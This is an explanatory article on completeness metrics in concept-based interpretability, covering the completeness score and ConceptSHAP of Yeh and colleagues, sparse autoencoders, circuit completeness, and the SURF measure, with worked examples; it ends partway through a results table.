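# Completeness metrics: how much of a model's prediction a set of concepts explains

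## Models, layers, concepts and the meanings of "completeness"

A completeness metric measures how much of a trained neural network's behaviour a given set of concepts explains. Such metrics belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain in human terms how a network produces its outputs. A network stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading them. Researchers therefore describe its behaviour in terms of concepts, which are properties of the input that the network detects while computing its output, such as wheels in a picture or legal language in a text.

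An older style of explanation marks the individual pixels that mattered to a decision. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which 50 people judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption printed beneath it. With pixel maps, 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would give, while nearly everyone answered correctly with importance scores for the two concepts.

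### A network cut in two

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer outputs is its activation, a vector with d entries. Splitting the network at that layer gives two functions. The first, h, turns an input x into an activation a = h(x). The second, g, turns the activation into a prediction, so the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)).

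The analyst chooses where to cut the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a cut just before the end leaves g with a single linear step from 2,048 numbers to the class scores, while an earlier cut leaves more of the computation in g. Many image networks have a separate vector for each region of the picture. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) give the example of the fifth convolutional layer of the VGG-16 image classifier, which has 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each computed from a square of 164 by 164 pixels. They start at the layer nearest the prediction and work backwards, since later layers encode more abstract concepts. A language model has one vector per token (a word or a fragment of one), and the usual place to cut is the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

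### Concepts as directions

Most methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. To find it, researchers run inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not through h, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the separating plane is the concept's direction, c. With c scaled to length one, each input's concept score is the inner product a·c, which is large when the activation points along c. Yeh and colleagues also set scores below a threshold to zero, reasoning that a low inner product means only that the input is not close to the concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which a concept is any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1 and the network may represent it by several numbers.

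The importance scores in the study of 50 people were TCAV scores. For a given class and concept, the TCAV score is the fraction of the class's examples on which the class score rises when the activation moves a tiny step along c. This shows whether a concept affects the prediction, but not whether a set of concepts accounts for it. Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still, taken together, be a very poor guide to what the model will do. Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness measure to address this gap.

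Suppose a model uses eleven concept scores, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its class score is 0.1 times the sum of the first ten plus 5 times the eleventh, and it answers "yes" whenever the class score is positive. A step along any of the first ten directions raises the class score on every input, so each of those concepts has a TCAV score of 1, the maximum. But together they can shift the class score by at most 1 in either direction, while the eleventh shifts it by 5. The eleventh score therefore always determines the answer, and someone who knows only the other ten can predict the answer no better than chance. Recording the size of each effect would help here, but a concept nobody has looked for would have no recorded effect. Only testing the whole set of concepts against the model's output would reveal that it is missing.

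### Encoders and decoders

Such a test needs an encoder E, which turns the activation a into one score per concept, and usually a decoder D, which turns the scores into a reconstruction â = D(E(a)). The decoder nearly always multiplies each concept's direction by its score and adds up the results. The residual, a − â, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

Several methods that were developed separately all produce such a pair. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote them as one problem. The activations of many inputs form the rows of a matrix A, and each method looks for a matrix of scores U and a matrix of directions V whose product UVᵀ is as close as possible to A in squared error. The methods differ only in the constraints they place on U and V.

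K-means clustering gives each input a score of 1 for the nearest cluster centre and 0 for every other, so the reconstruction is that centre. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to one another and allows any score, positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts cannot cancel one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the scores with a small neural network and allows only a few of them to be nonzero. The table applies each method to the same two-number activation, (3, 1), with directions picked by hand for illustration.

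| Method | Directions | Scores | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (4, 0), (0, 4) | 1, 0 | (4, 0) | 2 |
| PCA, one component | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| NMF | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2, 1 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.32) | 0, 0, 3.16 | (3, 1) | 0 |

In most of these methods, the dictionary has far fewer directions than real activations have dimensions, so the fit is no longer exact. On the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA has the lowest error because, by a theorem, no other set of the same number of directions gives a lower squared error. But none of its scores were zero, compared with 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means, so every concept takes part in describing every image. Its directions also changed the most when the team extracted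 them again from different subsets of the images.

PCA has a further limit: it cannot supply more directions than the activation has dimensions. Many researchers believe that networks represent more concepts than that, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles and relying on few of them being present at once. They call this superposition, and it is the reason for the large dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on the residual streams of small language models. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix M, adds a constant vector and replaces negative results with zero; the decoder multiplies the scores by the transpose of M. Training minimises

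‖a − â‖² + α × (sum of the scores),

where the second term pushes most scores to zero and α sets how hard it pushes. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest scores. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use settings typical of current practice, with four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions and 64 scores kept per token.

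*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines sparsity, written L0, as the average number of directions active on one input. Reconstruction quality means little without it. PCA with all d components reconstructs every activation exactly, but it needs d scores and only rotates the axes. Low L0 does not guarantee a useful dictionary either. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary would have a separate entry for each activation and would be uninformative. They recommend comparing autoencoders at L0 values from 20 to 200.

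### Three questions for a set of concepts

For language models, we also need the cross-entropy loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has fallen by about a tenth.

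With the split model and an encoder and decoder in hand, one can ask three things about a set of concepts:

1. Do the concept scores contain enough to recover the prediction?
2. Does the decoder rebuild the activation?
3. Does the model still work when its second part runs on the rebuilt activation?

Kůr and colleagues define an error for each meaning of completeness. For recovery, they compare the model's output f(x) with the best output that any function could compute from the scores E(h(x)). For rebuilding, they compare h(x) with D(E(h(x))). For the working model, they compare f(x) with g(D(E(h(x)))), the original second part applied to the reconstruction. Common metrics follow the same division. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is the accuracy recovered from concept scores, rescaled so that chance is 0 and the full model is 1. Variance explained is the share of the variation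 in activations that the reconstruction captures, and its complement is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Loss recovered is measured by splicing, which means replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs. It expresses the resulting rise in cross-entropy relative to the rise caused by removing the activation altogether.

The answers can differ even in the two-number example. Suppose that the second part of the model uses only the first number of the activation. PCA's reconstruction (3, 0) is then an imperfect copy of (3, 1), but it gives the same prediction. Now suppose that a faulty decoder doubles the reconstruction to (6, 0). The spliced model's prediction is then wrong, although the score of 3 still contains all the information needed for the correct one. A different recovery map (the fixed or learned function that maps scores back to activations or predictions)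 would correct the error by halving the result.

### Attribution completeness and circuit completeness

"Completeness" has other meanings elsewhere in interpretability. Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the features of the input, and a method is complete if these contributions add up to the output at that input minus the output at a neutral baseline, such as a black image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients, a method that satisfies completeness by adding up the slope of the function along the straight line from baseline to input. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that relies on the slope there attributes none of the output of 1 to x, while integrated gradients attributes all of it.

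The rule fixes the total of the contributions but not how it is divided among them. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing assigns half to each. Both methods are complete. A correct total also doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the original model's prediction. Kůr and colleagues show that when the decoder and the second part of the model are both linear (up to a constant), the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the output of the spliced model. That output may still be far from the original model's.

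Circuit completeness concerns components instead of concepts. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts that carries out some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. With everything outside the circuit switched off, 87% of the gap remained, a measure of what they call faithfulness.

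Their completeness criterion is harder to meet. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The criterion is meant to catch redundancy. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the answer, one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only that one misses half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Disabling all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output shrank the gap by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Tests on random subsets and on whole classes of heads suggested that the circuit was complete, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap.

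Checking every subset is infeasible, since even 26 heads have about 67 million. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a test from earlier work that needs less computation. They remove the entire circuit from the model and check whether performance collapses. They attribute most incompleteness to the either-or arrangement just described, because a search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard one of the two paths.

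Circuits can also have concepts as their nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) diagram such circuits for individual prompts and represent the reconstruction error as a separate, uninterpreted error node. The completeness of a set of concepts at one layer is still different from the completeness of a circuit. For example, if two concepts always occur together and either is enough for the prediction, a set containing only one of them recovers every answer and gets a full completeness score, though the model may be using both.

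## Prediction recovered from concept scores

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is based on the statistical idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to a question. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the results adds no information about the bias. On this view, a set of concepts is complete when its scores are a sufficient statistic for the model's output. Anyone who knew the scores could then predict the output without the activation. If they could not, the model must rely on something that none of the concepts captures.

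### From activations to a score

For each part of the input, such as a region of a picture or a run of words, Yeh and colleagues scale the activation vector to length one and take its inner product with every concept direction. They set results below a threshold β to zero and scale the resulting list to length one. They then join the lists for all the parts end to end to get the concept scores s(x).

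Suppose an input has two parts with activations (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.86), the two concept directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the threshold β is 0.2. The first part has inner products 0.6 and 0.8, which pass the threshold and already form a vector of length one, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. The second has 0.1 and 0.5. The threshold removes the 0.1, and rescaling turns the 0.5 into 1. The input's concept scores are therefore (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1). They omit the largest entry of the second activation, 0.86, because neither concept points in that direction. They also lose the strength of the second concept in that part, since 0.3 or 0.9 would also have become 1. Yeh and colleagues rescale for numerical stability, but this keeps only the proportions between concepts within each part.

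A recovery map r then turns the scores back into something the size of the original activation, and the model's own second part, g, makes a prediction from it. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units for r, and train it while keeping the model's weights fixed. They say they keep g instead of training a new classifier on the scores because the measure then takes account of the model under study and there is much less to train.

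The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. If r may be any function, it only has to pick, for each pattern of scores, some activation that g assigns to the desired class, so the original layers hardly restrict the result. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues describe the recovered accuracy as that of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores.

The completeness score rescales this accuracy:

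η = (A_c − A₀) / (A_f − A₀)

A_c is the highest validation accuracy that any recovery map achieves when g is applied to its output, A_f is the accuracy of the full model, and A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing. For a classifier with 50 equally common classes, A₀ is 0.02. If the model is right on 90% of images and the concept scores give 72%, the completeness score is (0.72 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.795. When an input can have several labels at once, Yeh and colleagues treat each label as a yes-or-no question and use the accuracy over all of them.

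A low completeness score can mean that the concepts are inadequate or that the recovery map r was too small or badly trained, since training does not necessarily find the best map. The first version of the work, *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), avoided this ambiguity by using a fixed map. It replaced each activation with its projection onto the space spanned by the concept directions, then compared the resulting loss with that of the full model. Under very strict assumptions about g, the directions that PCA finds maximise this score. A learned map generally gives higher completeness scores because it can use information in the concept scores whatever form it takes, and if it is flexible enough, it can give even random directions a high completeness score.

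### All but one of the concepts

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive or (XOR) to show why concepts need to be tested as a set. The input has m features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each feature is a concept. The model outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1, and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows every feature but the last can only guess the output, because it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The recovered accuracy is therefore 0.5, the same as chance, and the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises the score to 1.

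A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this example pathological and wrote that concepts usually carry partial information. The score does give credit for partial information, which a majority vote among three such features shows but XOR does not. An observer who knows one feature predicts the majority correctly 75% of the time, for a score of 0.5. Knowing two features also gives 75%, because half the time they agree and determine the majority, and half the time they disagree and the observer has to guess. Knowing all three gives a score of 1. The second concept therefore adds nothing to the score, although the model treats all three features alike.

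The reviewer also had the practical worry that, if concepts help only once all of them are present, a search that improves the set in small steps has nothing to guide it until the end.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

The score belongs to the whole set, but people also want to know which concepts matter most. The majority vote shows that the increase from adding a concept depends on which others are already there. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced along with the score, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the concepts could arrive. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. For a set of m concepts, the share of concept i is

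s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where S runs over all the subsets that leave out concept i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For an XOR of two concepts, whichever concept comes first adds 0 to the completeness score and the other adds 1, so each concept's average over the two orders is one half. In the majority vote, a concept adds 0.5 if it comes first, 0 if second and 0.5 if third, so each of the three concepts gets one third.

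The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Yeh and colleagues list in their preprint:

- The shares add up to the completeness score of the full set (efficiency).
- Two concepts that make the same difference to every subset get equal shares (symmetry).
- A concept that never changes the score gets 0 (dummy).
- If two scoring functions are added together, each concept's shares add too (additivity).

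A concept's share depends on which other concepts are in the list. If an exact copy of A, called A′, is added to the two-concept XOR, the score is 1 for any set that contains B and at least one of A and A′. B completes the set in four of the six possible orders, so its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while A and A′ get 1/6 each. A's share falls to a third of what it was, although neither A nor the model has changed. Near-duplicates in a list of concepts can therefore make an important concept look minor.

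The shares are also hard to compute exactly, because every subset needs its own completeness score and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets. Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression on a sample of subsets. They also compute shares for each class separately, measuring accuracy only on inputs of that class. The average of a concept's class shares, weighted by class size, equals its overall share.

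### Searching for complete concepts

Since the score depends on the concept directions, one can search for directions that make it high. Yeh and colleagues adjust the directions and the recovery map together by gradient descent, maximising

log g_y(r(s(x))) + λ₁ × closeness − λ₂ × overlap

The first term is the log of the probability that the model's second part gives to the true class y. It replaces accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. Closeness is the average inner product between each concept and the K parts of the training inputs nearest to it, with K set to half the average class size. It favours concepts whose nearest examples are strongly alike, so that a person can tell from the examples what the concept is. Overlap is the average inner product between different concepts, and penalising it keeps them distinct. In their preprint, Yeh and colleagues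 recommend the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that still leave the completeness score high, usually above 0.95.

Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on images for which they knew the right answer. Each image could contain any of 15 shapes in random colours, but only 5 shapes mattered. The network answered 15 yes-or-no questions about those 5, such as whether at least one of shapes 2, 3 and 4 was present, or exactly one of shapes 2 and 3, with 99.9% accuracy. They then compared the five concepts their method found with five each from k-means, PCA and ACE, a method that clusters segments of images and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten nearest image patches for each concept and named the shape they had in common. Each student judged two methods, and eight students judged each method. Yeh and colleagues also computed an alignment score, which is the accuracy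 with which the concept directions detect the five true shapes.

The second test used Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-V3 classifier with 90% accuracy. The search produced 70 concepts. When two of them had an inner product above 0.95, Yeh and colleagues dropped one, which left 53. Ten people then saw four example images of a concept and tried to pick which of three other images belonged with them.

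| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Alignment score | Correct matches on animal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 | 73% |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 | 27% |
| K-means | 3.75 | 0.86 | 60% |
| ACE | 3.0 | 0.74 | not tested |

The result on shapes is more convincing than the one on photographs, because there is an independent standard to check it against and all eight judges found all five shapes. Among the rival methods, ACE found the same shape more than once, PCA's examples for one concept mixed two shapes, and one k-means concept had nothing to do with the five relevant shapes. On the photographs, each method supplied only three concepts, which gave 30 answers per method. The lead over k-means was 22 correct answers to 18, which is too little data to settle much. PCA scored slightly below the one third expected from guessing.

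The new method also had the highest completeness scores on both datasets. This was expected because its search maximises a quantity very close to this score, and the other methods do not. When Yeh and colleagues removed the completeness term from the search, the score dropped sharply. The shares for single classes are more informative about the classifier. One concept whose nearest examples show grass is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, so the scenery as well as the animal helps to recover these classes.

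The third test used film reviews, which a small network sorted into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Each concept's examples were runs of ten consecutive words. Four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97. With two equally common classes, that corresponds to a recovered accuracy of about 88.8%, just over one percentage point below the network's own. Common words near the first concept include "worst" and "awful"; near the second, "not" and "even"; near the third, "love" and "good"; and near the fourth, "excellent" and "perfectly".

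Yeh and colleagues then added five of a concept's nearest phrases to the end of every test review and measured the model's average score, which runs from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. The average was 0.516 beforehand, and the four concepts moved it to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 and 0.678. To check whether any added text would disturb the model, they also added five random sentences, which moved the average only to 0.498. This experiment is stronger evidence than the completeness score that the concepts influence the model, because it changes the input.

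The ConceptSHAP shares were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. The second concept has the largest share, although its phrases moved the prediction much less than those of the first. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first concept's blunt vocabulary would miss. A concept's share of the recovered accuracy does not measure how strongly it moves the prediction. The four shares add up to 0.901, but by the efficiency axiom they should add up to 0.97. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the gap. The regression used to estimate the shares may be responsible, though four concepts have only 16 subsets, few enough to score every one.

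### True labels and the model's own answers

Yeh and colleagues start by requiring the recovered output to be close to the model's output f(x), but their formula counts how often the recovered answer equals the true label y. Kůr and colleagues point out this mismatch, which matters whenever the model makes mistakes.

Two recovered predictors can have the same completeness score even if one disagrees with the model more often. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right. One predictor reproduces all 100 answers, including the 10 errors. Another gets those 10 inputs right but gets 10 others wrong. Both have 90% accuracy and so a completeness score of 1, but the second disagrees with the model on 20 inputs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves that the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. On a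 dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the paper reports a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction.

The limit for the film reviews is 21%, so a score of 0.97 is compatible with a recovered predictor whose predictions differ from the network's on a fifth of the reviews. There is no reason to think the real figure is close to that, since the recovered predictor works from the network's own activations, but the score does not rule it out. In the 50-class example, where the accuracies are 90% and 72%, agreement with the model could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

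The score can exceed 1 when the recovery map is trained on true labels, because the map may correct some of the model's errors. In the 50-class example, a recovered accuracy of 95% would give (0.95 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1.06. This predictor would describe the model less faithfully than one that reproduced its errors, which investigators often most want to explain.

To measure how much of a model's prediction the concepts explain, the recovered prediction should be compared with the model's prediction rather than the true label. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, do this by replacing every label with the model's output. They reason that someone studying how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions does not need to know whether the loan was later repaid. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness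 of Concept-Based Explanations*, present the formula of Yeh and colleagues alongside one from ICE, an NMF-based method. The ICE formula counts how often the recovered prediction and the original are the same class.

Agreement on the top class leaves much of the output unexamined. A predictor that gives "cat" 99% counts as matching a model that gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%. Kumar and Ahuja object that both formulas ignore errors on the remaining classes. They add that both ignore the importance an explanation assigns to each concept, so an explanation could rank its concepts wrongly without lowering its score. The recovery error of Kůr and colleagues meets the first objection because it covers the whole output.

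Reviewers of Yeh and colleagues' paper also questioned the analyst's choices of recovery map design, layer, number of concepts and threshold. Yeh and colleagues advise working back through the layers until the user is happy, which one reviewer found extremely subjective. On the synthetic images, completeness stayed above 0.93 across the tested ranges of the threshold and the two λ weights, but this result covers only those settings on an easy dataset. A completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing which layer and recovery map were used.

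### The score for a single yes-or-no concept

In the simplest case no recovery map needs training. Let the model's output be +1 or −1 and let the concept be either present or absent. For each of these two cases, the best guess is whichever answer the model gives more often. If the model's average output is μ, its more common answer has frequency (1 + |μ|) / 2. Feng and colleagues prove that the best recovered accuracy is therefore

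S = ½ + ½ × (p₁|μ₁| + p₀|μ₀|)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of inputs with and without the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's average outputs in each group.

Suppose that 40% of pictures have stripes and that a zebra detector answers "zebra" for 90% of these, so μ₁ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It answers "zebra" for 20% of the pictures without stripes, so μ₀ = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weighted sum of the absolute values is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, and S is 0.84. Guessing "zebra" whenever there are stripes matches the detector on 90% of the striped pictures, and guessing "no zebra" otherwise matches it on 80% of the rest, which also gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. Rescaling S with chance at one half gives (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68, which equals the weighted sum.

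The formula also shows that the completeness score depends heavily on A₀, the accuracy assigned to chance. Suppose the detector answers "zebra" for only 5% of pictures, and the concept is whether the photograph was taken on a Tuesday, which has no bearing on the answer. Then μ₁ and μ₀ are both −0.9, and S is 0.95. If A₀ is one half, this useless concept gets a completeness score of 0.90, because always guessing "no zebra" matches the detector 95% of the time. If A₀ is instead 0.95, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, the score is correctly 0. The two baselines are equal when the classes are equally common, but when one class is rare, a completeness score means little unless the baseline is known.

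### Sufficient concepts that the model does not use

Concept scores can predict a model's answer even when the model doesn't use those concepts. In an example from the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues, a model sorts pictures of cats and dogs by colour alone. The two species are equally common in the data, but 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Someone who knows only the species can therefore predict the model's answer 90% of the time, which gives the species concept a completeness score of 0.8. Yet replacing a white cat with a white dog doesn't change the model's answer. Yeh and colleagues use the example to argue for measuring causal effects, meaning the change in the model's average output when a concept is added to the input or removed from it. Measuring them requires either control over how the inputs are made or a generative model good enough to edit them.

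XOR is the opposite case. Each concept is necessary there, because flipping it always flips the output, but on its own it scores 0.

Feng and colleagues treat the completeness score as a measure of sufficiency and the TCAV score as a measure of necessity, meaning how strongly the concept is present among the inputs that the model assigns to a class. The link to TCAV is loose because their proof covers only an averaged version of the score at the last layer, and only when all the activations that the model assigns to the class point in almost exactly the same direction. For the averaged score and necessity to agree to within 0.1, the cosine between each of those activations and the class's weight vector must be at least 0.99875.

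In a narrower everyday sense, a concept is sufficient if its presence guarantees the answer. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that has 13 classes of cats, from Persian cats to cheetahs. Seeing a Persian cat is enough to answer yes to "is this a feline?" But if half of all pictures show felines, spread evenly over the 13 classes, the concept "Persian cat" has a completeness score of only 1/13. The score also depends on how well a concept predicts the answer when it is absent, and the absence of a Persian cat leaves most cases undecided.

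The 2019 preprint had a second definition that came closer to measuring whether the concepts were necessary. Yeh and colleagues subtracted from each activation its projection onto the concept directions, ran the rest of the model on the remainder, and measured how much the predictions still varied across inputs. If removal cut the variance to a quarter, the score was 0.75. The NeurIPS version dropped this definition. Kumar and Ahuja stress that setting a concept to zero can create activations unlike any that real inputs produce, and that a network's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handles real inputs. They consider removal tests unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark.

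Some papers report separate tests for keeping and removing concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that predict directly from a sparse set of concept scores. One test keeps only the concepts that contribute most to a prediction, and the other removes them. The control for each test uses the same number of concepts, chosen at random from those that favour the prediction. On a test set of 5,790 bird photographs, the five strongest concepts alone gave an accuracy of 76.46%, the same as the full set. Five concepts were enough partly because the model uses few at a time, which also makes the random control hard to beat.

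## Why random concepts can score as complete

The completeness score depends on what a recovery map can extract from the concept scores. Projecting an activation onto enough directions, even random ones, preserves most of its information, and a flexible recovery map can turn that information into the right prediction. A high score may therefore show only that the analyst used many directions and a flexible map, and meaningless directions might have scored just as well.

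### Counting dimensions

Suppose we choose two directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96), without regard to meaning. The activation (3, 1) from the earlier example then has concept scores of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and −0.28 × 3 + 0.96 × 1 = 0.12. Anyone who knows the directions can solve these two equations to recover 3 and 1. Similarly, in d dimensions, d random directions almost always give d independent equations, which determine the whole activation. The scores therefore determine every prediction the model makes from that activation, and the best recovery map gives a completeness score of 1.

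With fewer directions than dimensions, the loss is gradual. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves this for concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on the activation, and let λ be the largest variance of the activations along any direction. If a second linear classifier works only from scores on k random directions, its expected squared error in copying the first is at most

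λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Any weighted sum of the k scores equals the dot product of the activation with a vector in the span of the k directions. The nearest such vector to w is its projection onto that span. If the directions are random, the projection keeps on average k/d of the squared length of w. For an activation with 512 entries, that is a quarter with 128 random directions and half with 256.

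Real networks usually need far fewer directions than the bound suggests. If the activations lie in a flat subspace with r dimensions, r random directions are enough to recover them, however large d is. Predicting a class also takes much less information than rebuilding an activation. If every image of a class produced the same activation, a hundred classes would give a hundred points, and projecting them onto almost any direction would give a hundred different numbers. A sufficiently flexible map could then predict every class correctly from one random concept. Real activations scatter around their class centres, so one direction is not enough, but the scatter is small in a good classifier.

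In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested random words as concepts. They used CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same 512-dimensional space, to score each photograph by its similarity to a list of phrases. A linear classifier then used these scores to predict which of 200 bird species the photograph showed. With 512 phrases, random strings of one to five English words did as well as visual attributes that GPT-3 had written for the task. Cutting the list to 256 phrases made little difference, but with 64 the random strings did much worse than the attributes.

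Yan and colleagues suggest that random text embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, and that 512 of them therefore preserve all the information in the image. The angles need not be exactly right, as the two-number example shows, but near-duplicates add little because they point in almost the same direction. Phrases made of random colours plus "wings" did worse than random words in long lists but better in short ones, where their relevance to birds mattered more.

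### Three recovery maps

A fixed recovery map makes this less likely. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which factorises a layer's activations, rebuilds them from the concept scores and runs the rest of the model on the result. The paper reports a relative error as well as the top-class agreement described earlier. The relative error is the sum of |F − F̂| over the images divided by the sum of |F|, where F is the model's score for the true class and F̂ is the score after rebuilding.

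On ResNet-50, with 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA had the best fidelity, NMF was close behind, and clustering had the worst. But in tests with people, NMF's concepts were easier to interpret than PCA's. With 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

Kumar and Ahuja object to both this map and the learned one of Yeh and colleagues. They argue that a recovery map represents the calculation a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so it should be as simple as possible, with nothing extra to train. Their objections to the earlier formulas also imply that the map should use the concepts' importances and that the error should cover all the classes.

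Their own measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), meets these requirements at the model's last layer, where the score for class i is a linear function of the activation, w_i·a + b_i. Dividing the weight vector w_i by its length gives a concept direction, and the length itself is that concept's importance. SURF applies the same form to any explanation:

ŷ_i = b_i + Σ_k α_ik s_ik

Here s_ik is the score of concept k for class i, and α_ik is its importance. SURF never reconstructs the activation, so it does not penalize an explanation for omitting parts of the activation that the prediction does not need.

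SURF reports two errors. One is the absolute difference between ŷ_i and the model's own class score, averaged over all classes. The other converts the class scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Kumar and Ahuja want both because raw class scores have no fixed scale, while the probabilities depend mostly on the leading class.

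### Perfect and random explanations

There is no independent standard for how faithful an explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and gave each class one concept.

In the perfect explanation, each class's concept is the direction of its weight vector and the importance is that vector's length, which is the last layer written in another form. A second explanation keeps these directions but has random importances between 0 and 1. In a third, the directions are random too. A sound completeness measure should give the perfect explanation the full score, the second a lower one, and the third the lowest.

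The table shows how often the recovered prediction and the model's prediction were the same class, followed by the distance between their probabilities, both averaged over ten runs. Kumar and Ahuja trained the two-layer map of Yeh and colleagues in two ways, to match the model's probabilities (cross-entropy) and to match its class scores (absolute error).

| Recovery map | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
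|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cross-entropy | 9.02%, 0.865 | 9.02%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| Learned, absolute error | 6.13%, 0.883 | 6.13%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |
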